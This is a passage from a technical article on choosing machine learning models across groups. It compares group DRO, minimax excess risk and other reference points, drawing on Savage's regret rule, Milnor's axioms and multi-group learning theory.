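If the candidate set contains every group's true function, all the a_g are zero and the two references are the same. If the a_g are all equal, the two references also lead to the same choice.

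The slope example shows what happens if the approximation errors differ. Suppose the 5 in group 2's risk comes from a curve that no straight line can follow, with no noise. Group 2's best achievable loss is still 5, so minimax excess risk still gives a slope of 2. But its Bayes risk is now 0, so subtracting the Bayes risks leaves (θ − 1)² for group 1 and (θ − 3)² + 5 for group 2. Group 2's value is larger for every θ up to 3, so the answer is 3, the same as group DRO's. Subtracting the Bayes risks protects the other groups from a noisy group, but not from one that the candidate models fit badly.

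Hastings and colleagues argue that the learner should minimize distance to the true expected outcome. They also show that using the best-in-class reference comes close to this aim. If every group has some candidate within squared distance ε of the truth, then the minimax excess model's worst squared distance is at most ε above the lowest possible.

One advantage of the Bayes risk is that it doesn't change when the developer adds or removes candidate models, whereas R_g* can. But estimating it for a badly fitted group generally requires a model flexible enough to follow the curve. If the developer can deploy such a model, the better solution is to add it to the candidate set. If the model is too slow or too opaque to deploy, the developer can't avoid the error from the curve any more than the error from noise, so R_g* is the fairer measure of how low the group's loss could have been.

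### Treatment effects from several sites

In some problems, subtraction makes an otherwise unmeasurable objective measurable. Zhang, Huang and Imai (2024), in *Minimax Regret Estimation for Generalizing Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Multisite Data*, predict how much a treatment would change a person's outcome. Nobody can observe this change, because each person either receives the treatment or does not. The raw squared error of a prediction includes the variance of individual effects among people with the same features, which cannot be estimated from the data. Under minimax excess risk, this variance cancels, leaving the squared distance between the prediction and the average effect for people with those features. That average can be estimated at each site under standard assumptions.

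The method is intended for a new site where researchers know people's features but not how they respond to treatment. It assumes that the average effect there, as a function of the features, is a fixed weighted average of the effects at the known sites. Each site first fits its own model by any suitable method. The final model is a weighted average of these models, with weights q_s chosen to maximize

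Σ_s q_s E[τ_s²] − E[(Σ_s q_s τ_s)²],

where τ_s is site s's predicted effect and the averages run over people at the new site. This expression is the variance of the sites' predictions around their weighted average, so the chosen weights are those under which the sites disagree most. With slopes of 1 and 3 it equals 4q(1 − q), which is largest at q = 1/2 and gives the slope of 2 again. For maximin effects, Mo and colleagues show that the weights instead make the averaged prediction as small as possible.

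The sites need to share only their fitted models, so patient records can stay where they are. But the error bound depends on the least accurate site model, and every site must have people like those at the new site. Sites with intermediate effects can also end up with no weight. When the sites differ in a single coefficient, the solution is the midpoint of its highest and lowest values, however many sites lie between them, so one badly estimated extreme can move it. Zhang and colleagues let researchers cap any one site's weight if they have grounds for ruling out some combinations.

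Earlier work on maximin effects had averaged separately fitted models. Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2014), in *Magging*, replaced the usual equal-weight average of group estimates with one designed to keep only effects common to all the data. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2015), in *Confidence Intervals for Maximin Effects in Inhomogeneous Large-Scale Data*, added confidence regions valid for large samples.

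Freni and colleagues point out that a weighted average of the group models is generally not the best worst-case model when the features are distributed differently across groups. In their simulation with three such groups, Magging had an error of 4.48, measured against the true minimizer of the worst squared error, compared with 2.25 for a random forest trained on the worst-case objective. The treatment-effect method avoids this problem by measuring every site's error on the new site's population.

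### Differences, ratios and rescaling

Subtraction removes a constant added to a group's loss, but not a factor that multiplies it. If one language's speech loss is twice as large only because its recordings are twice as long, its excess is also twice as large. In the slope example, multiplying group 2's loss by 4 moves the minimax excess answer from 2 to about 2.33.

The same shift occurs if the feature has a variance of 4 in group 2 instead of 1, because the excess there becomes 4(θ − 3)². The developer probably shouldn't correct for it in this case, because the same slope error produces larger prediction errors in group 2, whereas the length effect in speech comes from how the loss adds up over a recording.

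When the loss is an error rate, noise can scale it as well as add to it. Suppose that hospital A's staff record 30% of diagnoses wrongly, at random. A model with a true error rate of r then has a measured error rate of 0.3 + 0.4r. The blood and age models, with true error rates of 6% and 20%, have measured rates of 32.4% and 38%. The age model's excess falls from 14 points to 5.6, although its diagnoses are no better. Subtraction removes the added 0.3 but not the factor of 0.4, so hospital A goes from having too much influence to having too little.

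Dividing by the reference, as in R_g(f)/R_g*, cancels any common factor but makes the result depend on the noise level again. In the slope example, the two ratios are equal when (θ − 1)² = (θ − 3)²/5, which gives a slope of about 1.62. With a noise variance of 100 in group 2, the slope would be 1.18. A noisy group therefore has less influence under a ratio, whereas it has more under group DRO. If a group has no noise and a perfect candidate, R_g* = 0 and the ratio is infinite for any model that makes an error there. In the guessing example, this would force the model to predict group 1's value of 0.1, regardless of group 2. Dividing by the null predictor's loss instead gives a slope of 4/3, which also depends on the noise.

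Another option is to subtract first and rescale afterwards. Agarwal and Zhang propose a version of minimax excess risk in which each distribution's excess has its own scaling factor, estimated from the data. A simpler choice is to divide the excess by the most that a model could gain over the null predictor:

[R_g(f) − R_g*] / [R_g(0) − R_g*].

This is the fraction of the possible improvement that the group misses. In the slope example, the possible improvements are 1 and 9, and the larger of the two groups' fractions is smallest at a slope of 1.5, where each group misses a quarter. The fraction doesn't change if we add noise to the outcomes, multiply a group's loss by a constant, or introduce random errors in recorded diagnoses. But it is unreliable for a group in which even the best candidate barely improves on the null predictor. The denominator is then close to zero, so a small sampling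 error in either reference can make that group look like the worst one.

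## Savage's regret rule and what it gives up

The best achievable loss R_g* is the only reference compared above that depends on which other models the learner could have chosen. Statisticians and economists were already arguing about this dependence in the early 1950s, when they compared rules for choosing without probabilities. Their results show that a rule can avoid this dependence and still ignore noise only if it gives up something else.

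### Wald's rule and Savage's amendment

The statistician Abraham Wald treated statistics as a matter of choosing actions. In 1939 he proposed that someone with no probabilities for the possible states of the world should choose the procedure whose largest expected loss is smallest (Giocoli, 2011, *From Wald to Savage*). He later described this as a game against Nature. Because the statistician doesn't know the true state, Wald thought it reasonable to act as if Nature had chosen it to cause harm, even though Nature has no such aim.

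Wald's loss was simply negative income. Leonard Savage, reviewing Wald's book in 1951, defined the loss differently. If I(a, s) is the income from act a in state s, the loss is

L(a, s) = max_a′ I(a′, s) − I(a, s),

which is how far the act falls short of the best act for that state. The two definitions agree if the best act in every state earns exactly zero. Savage at first took the second definition to be Wald's own. Savage (1954), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, reports that Wald disowned it, though he was tentatively sympathetic.

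Savage wanted the change because Wald's rule can make evidence worthless. In the review, which Manski quotes in *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*, Savage called the rule "ultra-pessimistic" and complained that in some cases "no amount of relevant experimentation" would alter the choice.

Savage's later example is a ladder that may be defective. Buying a new one costs 1 unit whatever the state of the old one. Using the old ladder costs 10 if it is defective and gains 1 if it is sound. Under Wald's rule, the owner buys a new ladder, because the worst result of buying is −1. Suppose a free test is right 95% of the time. If the owner follows the test and the ladder is defective, the average result is 0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × (−10) = −1.45. That is worse than −1, so the owner still buys under Wald's rule, and a more accurate test would not change this unless it were perfect.

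Under minimax regret, by contrast, the owner has a reason to run the test. Buying has a regret of 0 if the ladder is defective and 2 if it is sound, while using the ladder has regrets of 9 and 0. Following the test has average regrets of 0.45 and 0.10, so its worst regret is 0.45, compared with 2 for always buying.

A second example, which Savage takes from Hodges and Lehmann, has the same structure as the noisy groups in earlier sections. Someone watches n tosses of a coin and then names a number c between 0 and 1. The penalty is (1 − c)² if the next toss is heads and c² if it is tails. If the coin's true probability of heads is p, the expected penalty is

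(c − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term is noise, and it is largest for a fair coin. Naming 1/2 has an expected loss of 1/4 for every p, and any other number has a larger expected loss if the coin is fair. Wald's rule therefore gives 1/2 even after 100 tosses with 80 heads. Subtracting the noise leaves (c − p)², and the minimax regret answer for the same tosses is about 0.77. The worst-case expected excess loss of the minimax regret rule is about 0.002, compared with 0.25 for always naming 1/2.

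The problem also arises in medicine, where Manski considers a planner who knows the success rate of an existing treatment and has trial data on a new one that might be worse. Under the worst-case rule, the planner keeps the existing treatment whatever the trial shows. Under minimax regret, when any success rate is possible for the new treatment, the planner comes close to choosing the treatment with the higher observed success rate.

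Savage's argument has limits, because subtracting the unavoidable loss removes only one cause of ignored evidence and does not guarantee that the choice will depend on the data. *Minimax, Information and Ultrapessimism* (Parmigiani, 1992) gives an example in which minimax regret is ultra-pessimistic in Savage's sense and Wald's rule is not. Manski also lists a case in which minimax regret ignores the data altogether, when people differ in a continuous characteristic and nothing is assumed about how their responses to treatment vary with it.

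### From payoff tables to groups

To apply this theory to learning, we can treat groups as states, models as acts and negative risk as the payoff. Wald's rule, also called maximin because it maximizes the minimum payoff, then becomes group DRO, and Savage's becomes minimax excess risk. One difference is that only one of Wald's states is true, whereas hospitals A and B both exist, so the learner is uncertain about the mixture of patients the model will be used on.

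Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, compare the rules on a small table.

| Act | Payoff, state 1 | Payoff, state 2 | Lowest payoff | Regret, state 1 | Regret, state 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A2 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Maximin selects A2, whose payoff is 1 higher than A1's in the bad state and 10 lower in the good state. Minimax regret selects A1. If we subtract each payoff from 30 and treat the result as a percentage error rate, A1 is a model with errors of 30% and 10% in the two groups, and A2 is a model with errors of 29% and 20%.

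Minimax regret does not always favour the good state. If A2's payoff of 10 becomes 19.5, its largest regret falls to 0.5 and minimax regret chooses A2. Maximin chooses A2 in both cases, because state 2 does not affect either act's lowest payoff.

Maximin can also fail to distinguish a good act from a useless one. Puppe and Schlag describe a firm that makes a product at a cost of 1 and has one customer, who will pay up to 4. The firm and a competitor each charge a whole number from 0 to 4, and the customer buys from the cheaper. Maximin rates prices of 1, 2, 3 and 4 as equally good because each earns nothing if the competitor charges 0, even though a price of 1 never earns anything. Minimax regret selects 3, which always earns within half a unit of the best possible profit given the competitor's price.

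### Eight requirements

*Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) compared such rules by the axioms they satisfy. It circulated as a RAND memorandum before appearing in a book in 1954. The table restates the axioms in terms of models and groups, and adds a rule that minimizes the average risk with every group weighted equally.

| Requirement | Meaning | Group DRO | Minimax excess risk | Equal-weight average |
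|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | The rule ranks all the available models, with ties allowed, and the ranking has no cycles | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Symmetry | The names of groups and models don't matter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Domination | A model with lower risk in every group ranks higher | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Continuity | A ranking that holds for tables of risks approaching some limit also holds at the limit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
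| Convexity | Choosing at random between two tied models is no worse than using either | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Column duplication | Adding an exact copy of a group changes nothing | Yes | Yes | No |
| Column linearity | Adding the same amount to every model's risk in one group changes nothing | No | Yes | Yes |
| Row adjunction | Adding a model does not reorder the others | Yes | No | Yes |

Row adjunction is Milnor's name for the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Convexity excludes rules that rank models only by their best case. Under such a rule, two models with risks of (0, 1) and (1, 0) across two groups would tie, since each has a best case of 0. Tossing a coin between them gives an expected risk of 1/2 in both groups, so the rule would rank the coin toss below either model.

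### Noise as an added constant

Column linearity formalizes immunity to group noise. Outcome noise adds the same amount to every model's squared error in a group, and therefore to R_g*, so the excess risks and the ranking stay the same.

In Savage's coin example, a person must guess the type of an odd coin, and pays a tax of 10 if it is a penny or receives a bonus of 20 if it is a dime. The guess can't affect the tax or bonus, so neither enters the regret.

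Puppe and Schlag find that column linearity has "little intuitive appeal" and follow Herman Chernoff in using the independence axiom instead. This axiom requires that the ranking of acts stay the same if, with some fixed probability, the outcome depends only on the state and not on the chosen act. In a unified treatment of the common decision rules, Stoye (2011) also finds that independence is what leads to minimax regret rather than maximin.

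We can test this on the hospital example. Suppose specialists now diagnose a random half of the patients at each hospital, with an error rate of 30% at A and zero at B, and the model diagnoses the rest. The overall error rates become 18% at A and 16% at B with the blood model, and 25% and 15% with the age model. Group DRO originally selected the age model, whose worst error rate was 30% compared with 32% for the blood model. It now selects the blood model, at 18% compared with 25%, although neither model has changed. Minimax excess risk still selects the blood model, because the worst excess risks halve, from 2 points to 1 for the blood model and from 14 to 7 for the age model.

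### What singles out each rule

Milnor showed that maximin is the only rule that satisfies every requirement in the table except column linearity. Puppe and Schlag outline his proof. Symmetry and row adjunction first imply that only the set of an act's payoffs matters, not which state yields each one. Domination and column duplication then imply that only the highest and lowest payoffs in that set matter. Finally, convexity implies that only the lowest matters.

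The axioms for minimax regret include column linearity and a weaker form of row adjunction, which applies only when the added act is not uniquely best in any state. The proof first uses column linearity to make the best payoff the same in every state. In learning terms, this subtracts each group's best achievable risk, R_g*, from its risk, so that the best achievable value is zero for every group. The rest of the proof follows the one for maximin. Minimax excess risk therefore results from making this subtraction and then applying the worst-case argument.

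These results assume that the same payoffs are possible in every state. Puppe and Schlag relax this and require only that the ranges overlap, so that for any two states the best possible payoff in one is strictly higher than the worst possible payoff in the other. (With ranges that differ between states, they add a weak form of independence to the axioms for maximin.)

When the states' payoffs don't overlap, the axioms no longer determine a single rule. Suppose that state 1 can only yield 0 or 1, and state 2 only 10, 20 or 25. Maximin then compares acts only by their payoffs in state 1. But a rule that ignores state 1 and maximizes the lowest payoff in the good states satisfies the same axioms, and it selects A1 instead of A2. Symmetry would normally prevent this, but it imposes no constraint here because the two states have no payoffs in common to exchange. The characterization of minimax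 regret fails in the same way, even though regret compares payoffs only within a state.

This weakens the axiomatic case for group DRO where noise differences are extreme. If every model has a higher risk in the noisy group than any model has in the others, the axioms don't require the learner to base its choice on the noisy group. When risk is measured by error rate, the groups' ranges of risk usually overlap, because a bad enough model can make many errors in any group.

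### Why no rule has everything

Group DRO lacks column linearity, and minimax excess risk lacks row adjunction. No rule that satisfies ordering, symmetry, domination and column duplication can have both properties. This follows from Milnor's first result, because maximin is the only rule that meets all the requirements besides column linearity, which it violates. A short direct argument also shows where each familiar rule fails.

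Start with two groups and two models, with risks of (1, 0) and (0, 1). Exchanging the names of the groups turns each model into the other, so by symmetry they tie. Now add a copy of the second group. By column duplication they still tie, so

(1, 0, 0) ties with (0, 1, 1).

By symmetry again, (1, 0, 0) also ties with (0, 1, 0). Put all three models in one candidate set. Row adjunction preserves both ties, and ordering then implies that (0, 1, 1) ties with (0, 1, 0). Row adjunction also lets us remove (1, 0, 0) without breaking this tie. Both remaining models have a risk of 1 in group 2, and column linearity allows us to subtract it:

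(0, 0, 1) ties with (0, 0, 0).

So an extra unit of risk in group 3 makes no difference. By symmetry the same is true of any group, and by column linearity it remains true whatever constants we add to the other groups. We can therefore make the model worse one group at a time without changing its rank:

(0, 0, 0) ties with (0, 0, 1), which ties with (0, 1, 1), which ties with (1, 1, 1).

But (0, 0, 0) has lower risk than (1, 1, 1) in every group, so domination requires (0, 0, 0) to rank higher. The requirements therefore contradict each other.

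Group DRO avoids the contradiction because its ranking changes after the subtraction. Before it, (0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 0) are tied with a worst risk of 1, but afterward their worst risks are 1 and 0. Minimax excess risk avoids the contradiction because its ranking changes when we remove (1, 0, 0). While that model is available, group 2's best achievable loss is 0, and all three models have a worst excess of 1. Without it, group 2's best achievable loss is 1, so (0, 1, 1) has a worst excess of 1 and (0, 1, 0) has a worst excess of 0.

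Even without column linearity, the remaining requirements are restrictive. The blog post *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* gives a simplified proof of a 1951 result by Leonid Hurwicz. The result covers rules that rank any two options the same way whatever other options are available, ignore the names of states, and are unaffected by merging states with identical results. If such a rule also respects a weak form of dominance, it can depend only on an option's best and worst cases. When the states are groups, such a rule could not rank a model higher for doing better on a group between those extremes.

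### Averaging and the counting of groups

The equal-weight average avoids the contradiction because it violates column duplication where the argument first uses it. It rates (1, 0) and (0, 1) as tied, but after the second column is copied, their averages are 1/3 and 2/3. It satisfies column linearity because adding a constant to a column moves every model's average by the same amount, and it satisfies row adjunction because no model's average depends on the other models.

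A drawback of averaging is that the choice depends on how the developer counts groups. In the hospital example, the blood model averages 19% and the age model 25%. Suppose hospital B files its records as eight departments whose patients all have the same distribution. There are now nine groups, and the averages become about 29.1% for the blood model and 28.9% for the age model. The choice switches to the age model, although the patients and predictions are the same. Group DRO and minimax excess risk are unaffected, since copying a group does not change the maximum.

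A developer who knows each group's real share of patients can avoid this by weighting the groups by those shares. Dividing hospital B into eight departments also divides its share, so the weighted average stays the same. This weighting gives up symmetry instead, because groups with different shares no longer count equally.

Giving up symmetry can be sensible. Savage imagined an even-money bet, made in the 1950s, that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Minimax regret treats the two outcomes alike, so a bettor who followed it would toss a coin to decide whether to accept. Savage thought almost anyone would rather bet against obsolescence. In his own theory, a person assigns each state a personal probability and maximizes expected payoff. In a preface written in 1971, he listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of traditional statistics.

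Subtracting the loss of a fixed baseline, such as the null predictor, also gives up symmetry, but between models instead of groups. Noise still cancels, and adding another candidate doesn't change the reference. The rule can have both properties because it treats one model as special, whatever its performance. As the last section described, the drawback is that the answer can depend heavily on the choice of baseline.

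### Chernoff's objection

In 1954 Chernoff criticized minimax regret for violating the independence of irrelevant alternatives. We can see the problem by adding a third act, A3, with payoffs of 12 and 0, to Puppe and Schlag's table. This raises the best payoff in state 1 from 1 to 12.

| Act | Payoff, state 1 | Payoff, state 2 | Largest regret without A3 | Largest regret with A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
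| A1 | 0 | 20 | 1 | 12 |
| A2 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| A3 | 12 | 0 | – | 20 |

Adding A3 changes the minimax regret choice from A1 to A2, even though A3 has the largest regret of the three. Savage compared this to a customer who switches from chicken to duck after learning that the butcher also has geese. The choice between trained models can reverse in the same way.

Savage accepted that one can't claim a rule with this property identifies the best act. He defended it as a rule of thumb for cases where the smallest achievable worst regret is itself small. Someone who follows the rule can then say that no state would make the choice a serious mistake, even if a critic has reasons to expect more from another act. By this standard, minimax excess risk is most convincing when its worst excess is small, and a developer whose worst excess is large has little defense against a critic.

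Savage also reinterpreted the "states" as people who must act together but hold different opinions. Each person's regret is how much more they expect to lose from the group's choice than from their own favourite act. A new option can then reasonably change the compromise. A banquet committee about to agree on chicken might switch to duck when it learns that goose is available, because some members now have more to give up. This interpretation suits hospitals that must share one model, since a new candidate can show that one of them is giving up more than anyone knew. Savage admitted that the rule is "flagrantly undemocratic", because an opinion has the same influence however many people hold it. Likewise, a hospital with 100 patients counts as much as one with 10,000.

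A more recent response, Stoye's (2011) *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, uses failures of independence to identify *ambiguity*, meaning uncertainty to which the chooser does not attach definite probabilities. Someone who maximizes expected payoff with fixed probabilities never reverses their ranking of two acts because a third becomes available, so such a reversal shows that the chooser was not relying on fixed probabilities.

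Puppe and Schlag describe a rule by Hayashi that minimizes the largest expected regret over a set of possible probability distributions. The rule is the same as minimax regret if the set contains every distribution, and the same as maximizing expected payoff if it contains only one.

The table shows how narrowing the set can remove a reversal. Let q be the probability of state 2, or group 2's share of the population. A1's payoff is 10 higher than A2's in state 2 and 1 lower in state 1, so A1 has the higher expected payoff whenever 10q > 1 − q, or q > 1/11. If the developer knows that group 2 makes up at least 10% of the population, A1 has the lower expected regret for every possible share, and no additional model can place A2 above it. With A3 available, for example, the largest expected regrets are 10.8 for A1 and 10.9 for A2. The reversal is still a problem when the shares are unknown,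 but Stoye's reading suggests a remedy, since even a rough lower limit on a group's share can settle the choice between two models.

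## Fixing the set of candidate models

Savage's customer changed an order because geese were available, even though nobody bought one. An example from Agarwal and Zhang with two groups and three candidates shows how the same thing can happen with trained models.

| Model | Risk, group 1 | Risk, group 2 | Worst risk | Excess, group 1 | Excess, group 2 | Worst excess | Worst excess without model 1 |
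|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | – |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.01 |

(Agarwal and Zhang write model 3's risk on group 1 as 0.5 + ε, for a small ε. The table uses ε = 0.01.)

Minimax excess risk selects model 2, while group DRO selects model 3, which Agarwal and Zhang consider "arguably the right choice". Model 3's risk is 0.01 higher than model 2's on group 1 and 0.5 lower on group 2.

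We can extend Agarwal and Zhang's example by removing model 1, which neither rule selected. The best achievable loss on group 1 then rises from 0 to 0.5, and group 2's stays at 0.4. Model 3's worst excess falls from 0.51 to 0.01, while model 2's is still 0.5. Minimax excess risk therefore switches from model 2 to model 3, while Group DRO selects model 3 with or without model 1.

Someone who prefers model 2 could exploit this by submitting model 1. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, warn that firms could manipulate a planner's minimax regret choice between their projects in a similar way. With models, a person would find a group on which their preferred model has the lowest risk, then add a model that does far better there and badly elsewhere. If the improvement is large enough, every existing model has its largest excess risk on that group,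 and the preferred model's is the smallest.

Comparing models two at a time doesn't help. With only two candidates, minimax excess risk selects the one with the larger advantage on any single group, and Anderson and Zachary point out that such comparisons can form a cycle. Suppose that models A, B and C have these error rates on three groups:

- A: 10%, 20%, 30%
- B: 30%, 10%, 20%
- C: 20%, 30%, 10%

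A beats B because it is 20 points better on the first group and only 10 points worse on each of the others. In the same way, B beats C and C beats A. A developer who compares each new model only with the current one could replace A with C, C with B, and B with A again. When all three are candidates, they tie.

### Mixing models

Part of the trouble in the first example is that the learner must choose a single model. Suppose the learner can instead draw a model at random for each prediction, using model 1 with probability p and model 3 otherwise. The expected excess is then 0.51(1 − p) on group 1 and 0.6p on group 2. These are equal at p ≈ 0.46, where both are about 0.28, well below model 2's 0.5.

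A learner who can randomize has no reason to use model 2, because drawing model 1 for 2% of predictions and model 3 for the rest gives lower risk than model 2 on both groups (0.4998 on group 1 and 0.412 on group 2). But the minimax mixture still gives group 2 a high risk, 0.68 compared with 0.4 under model 3. Deleting model 1 still changes the minimax mixture, to about 2% model 2 and 98% model 3. This is less surprising than before, because the original mixture used model 1.

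Randomizing between models may be impractical, a problem that Halpern and Leung (2013) note for decisions in general in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*. A developer can often average the models' predictions instead. For squared error, the averaged prediction's loss is no higher than the expected loss of picking a model at random with the same weights, but averaging can also lower the references. If the earlier guessing problem has only two candidates, 0.3 and 0.6, every random mixture of them has a loss of at least 0.26 on group 2. A weighted average can give a guess of 0.5, which has a loss of 0.25 on that group and so lowers its reference.

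A candidate set is *convex* if it contains every weighted average of its members. Agarwal and Zhang note that we can make any set convex by adding those averages, but convexity does not stop the answer from depending on the set. Take the two groups with means of 0.1 and 0.5 again. If the candidates are all constants from 0 to 1, minimax excess risk gives 0.3. Now allow only constants from 0.2 to 0.5. This set is also convex and still contains 0.3, but the best guess for group 1 is now 0.2, which raises that group's reference by 0.01. The two excess risks are equal when

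(c − 0.1)² − 0.01 = (c − 0.5)², so c = 0.3125.

More generally, if the lowest allowed guess is a, with a between 0.1 and 0.3, minimax excess risk's answer is 0.3 + 1.25(a − 0.1)². Group DRO's answer in this problem was 0.3 + 1.25s, where s was group 2's noise variance. Removing group 1's best guesses therefore reduces group 1's influence on minimax excess risk's answer, just as noise in group 2 reduces it on group DRO's.

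### Which additions can matter

Adding a model can change the ranking of the existing ones only if the new model is uniquely best on some group, with a lower risk there than every existing model. Otherwise every R_g* stays the same, and so does every existing model's excess risk. This is the weaker form of row adjunction from the last section, which Puppe and Schlag call "Independence of Never-Uniquely-Best Alternatives". An added model that is not uniquely best on any group may still be selected.

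In the first example, model 1 passes this test on group 1, so adding it to the other two can reverse their ranking. Model 2 is not the best on either group when the other two are present, so adding or deleting it cannot change the ranking of models 1 and 3.

We can also bound the effect of adding a model. If the new model lowers the reference on each group g by δ_g, each existing model's worst excess either stays the same or rises by at most the largest δ_g. Two existing models therefore keep their order if their worst excesses differ by more than the largest δ_g. Without model 1, model 3's worst excess is 0.49 lower than model 2's. Adding model 1 lowers group 1's reference by 0.5, which is just enough to reverse their order.

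The blood and age models from the hospital example are much safer from a reversal. The blood model's worst excess risk is 2 points and the age model's is 14, a lead of 12 points. The Bayes risks are 4% at hospital A and 28% at hospital B, so no model that uses the current features can lower either reference by more than 2 points. The blood model will therefore stay ahead of the age model whatever other models the developer adds using those features. A new feature could lower the Bayes risk, so this guarantee would no longer hold.

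A developer who wants to add a model can measure its loss on held-out data from every group and compare the results with the current references. If it beats none of them, the developer only has to decide whether to select the new model. If it beats one, the developer can compare the improvement with the current model's lead. Before deleting a model, the developer should check whether it alone reaches the reference for some group. Testing a change to a whole class of models, such as a move to larger networks, requires training the new class on each group separately. Small improvements may be sampling error, so the test is less reliable for small groups.

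### Maximin safety and the decoy effect

Under minimax excess risk, adding a model that is worse than an existing one on every group changes nothing. Gulko and Leung (2018), in *Maximin Safety*, propose a rule for which such additions can matter. For each state, it measures how far an option is above the worst one available, then selects the option whose smallest margin is largest. In learning terms, the reference is the highest risk in the candidate set instead of the lowest. (Puppe and Schlag discuss the same rule as "maximin joy".)

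Gulko and Leung wanted to explain the *decoy effect*, in which people become more likely to choose an option when someone adds a clearly inferior version of it. They describe an experiment in which 106 people chose between $6 and a good pen, and 36% took the pen. Another 115 people could also choose an unattractive pen. Only 2% took it, but 46% took the good pen.

Maximin safety produces the same effect with the hospital models. The blood model has error rates of 6% and 32%, and the age model 20% and 30%. Each is the worst candidate at one hospital, so each has a smallest margin of zero and they tie. Adding a third model with error rates of 25% and 31%, worse than the age model at both hospitals, changes the age model's margins to 5 and 2 points and the blood model's to 19 and 0, so the age model wins. If the added model instead had error rates of 15% and 40%, worse than the blood model at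 both hospitals, the blood model would win.

Gulko and Leung consider their rule about as reasonable as minimax regret. Their rule seems a poor way to choose a model for deployment, though, because anyone can influence the result by building a bad model. To influence the result under minimax excess risk, someone would need to build a model that is better than the others on some group.

Using a reference between the best and worst losses doesn't solve the problem either. Anderson and Zachary suggest subtracting the mean or median result of all the options. In the first example, both versions select model 2 when model 1 is present and model 3 when it is absent. Unlike the best loss, the mean and median can also change when the same model is entered twice.

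### What changes the set in machine learning

Developers usually define the set of candidate models implicitly, through their choice of architecture, features, regularization and training budget. A change to any of these can change the references.

Regularization, for example, discourages large coefficients. In the earlier regression problem, the groups had slopes of 1 and 3, and minimax excess risk gave a slope of 2. Suppose the developer now allows no slope above 2.5. A slope of 2 is still allowed, but group 2's reference rises by 0.25, and the new answer is about 1.94, which is farther from group 2's best slope, the one the limit excluded.

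The other choices also affect the groups' references. A larger network may fit a pattern found in only one group, which lowers that group's reference and gives it more influence. Adding a test that only one hospital runs can do the same for that hospital. A short training budget has the opposite effect on a group whose loss falls slowly, because stopping early raises the lowest loss the learner can reach on that group.

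A higher reference also makes a group look better served than it is. Without model 1 in the first example, model 3 has a worst excess of 0.01, although its risk on group 1 is 0.51 and model 1's is zero. Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, warn that someone who wanted to discriminate against a group could fill the comparison set with models that work badly for it, or delete the features that identify it. They conclude that the choice of models and groups needs scrutiny separate from the guarantee.

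### Letting the model know the group

Giving the model access to group identity can remove the conflict between groups. In the guessing problem, a model that takes the group as an input can predict 0.1 for group 1 and 0.5 for group 2, which leaves no excess risk on either. Rothblum and Yona note that a learner can always combine the best model for each group in this way if the groups do not overlap.

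A model may be able to infer the group from the features even without a group label. A decision tree could check for the typical value that hospital B's software fills in for the blood result, then apply the age model to those patients and the blood model to everyone else. If very few of A's patients have the same value, the tree misdiagnoses about 6% of patients at A and 30% at B. Its excess risk relative to the original references is close to zero at both hospitals.

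Overlapping groups are harder because one patient may belong to several, such as women and people over 60. Rothblum and Yona require the predictor f to satisfy

R_g(f) ≤ min_{h in H} R_g(h) + ε for every group g,

where H is a benchmark set of models and ε is a small tolerance. The predictor does not have to belong to H. This freedom matters because, as *Multi-group Learning for Hierarchical Groups* (2024) points out, H may contain no single model with a low risk on every group. *A One-Inclusion Graph Approach to Multi-Group Learning* (2026) likewise notes that the learned classifier will generally lie outside H.

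One predictor can satisfy all these requirements because patients with identical features belong to the same groups. The prediction with the lowest expected loss for those patients is therefore best for all of their groups. A predictor that makes the best prediction for every patient has a risk at least as low as any benchmark model's on every group. The number of training examples that Rothblum and Yona's algorithm requires grows only logarithmically with the number of groups and the number of benchmark models.

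The argument works when a group's loss is the average of its members' losses. It can fail for other measures, such as the average of the false positive and false negative rates, because the effect of one mistake then depends on how many people in the group are healthy or ill. It also fails when patients with identical features have different chances of disease depending on their group, because no single prediction is best for both groups and the developer must still choose a compromise.

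### Separating the references from the choice

Rothblum and Yona use one set of models to define the references and another to choose from. In *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, Halpern and Leung (2016) make the same distinction for decisions that unfold over time. They write M for the menu that defines regret and M′ for the menu of options still open.

In their example, a student has an exam in two days, and the exam may be hard or easy. The payoffs below are invented to fit their conditions.

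| Plan | Payoff, hard exam | Payoff, easy exam | Worst regret, all plans in M | Worst regret, first plan dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 9 | 0 | 7 | – |
| Play, then study | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Play both days | 2 | 7 | 7 | 2 |

The student plans to play on the first day and study on the second. By the second day, she can no longer choose to study on both days. If she removes that option from M, playing again has the smaller worst-case regret, so she puts off studying. If she keeps it in M, she studies as planned. Halpern and Leung prove that a fixed M always prevents such reversals when no new information arrives.

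A developer can do the same by freezing the set of models that defines the references. Each model's worst excess then depends only on its own risks, so adding or removing another candidate cannot change the ranking of the rest. The frozen references work like the fixed baselines discussed earlier, except that they come from the best model for each group.

Freezing the references makes the selection consistent, but the first example shows that the selection still depends on when the developer freezes them. Suppose the developer freezes the references while all three models are in the set, then withdraws model 1 because it is too slow. Model 2 still wins, by 0.5 to 0.51. If the developer had frozen the references before anyone proposed model 1, model 3 would have won by 0.01 to 0.5, and it would have kept winning after model 1 joined the set.

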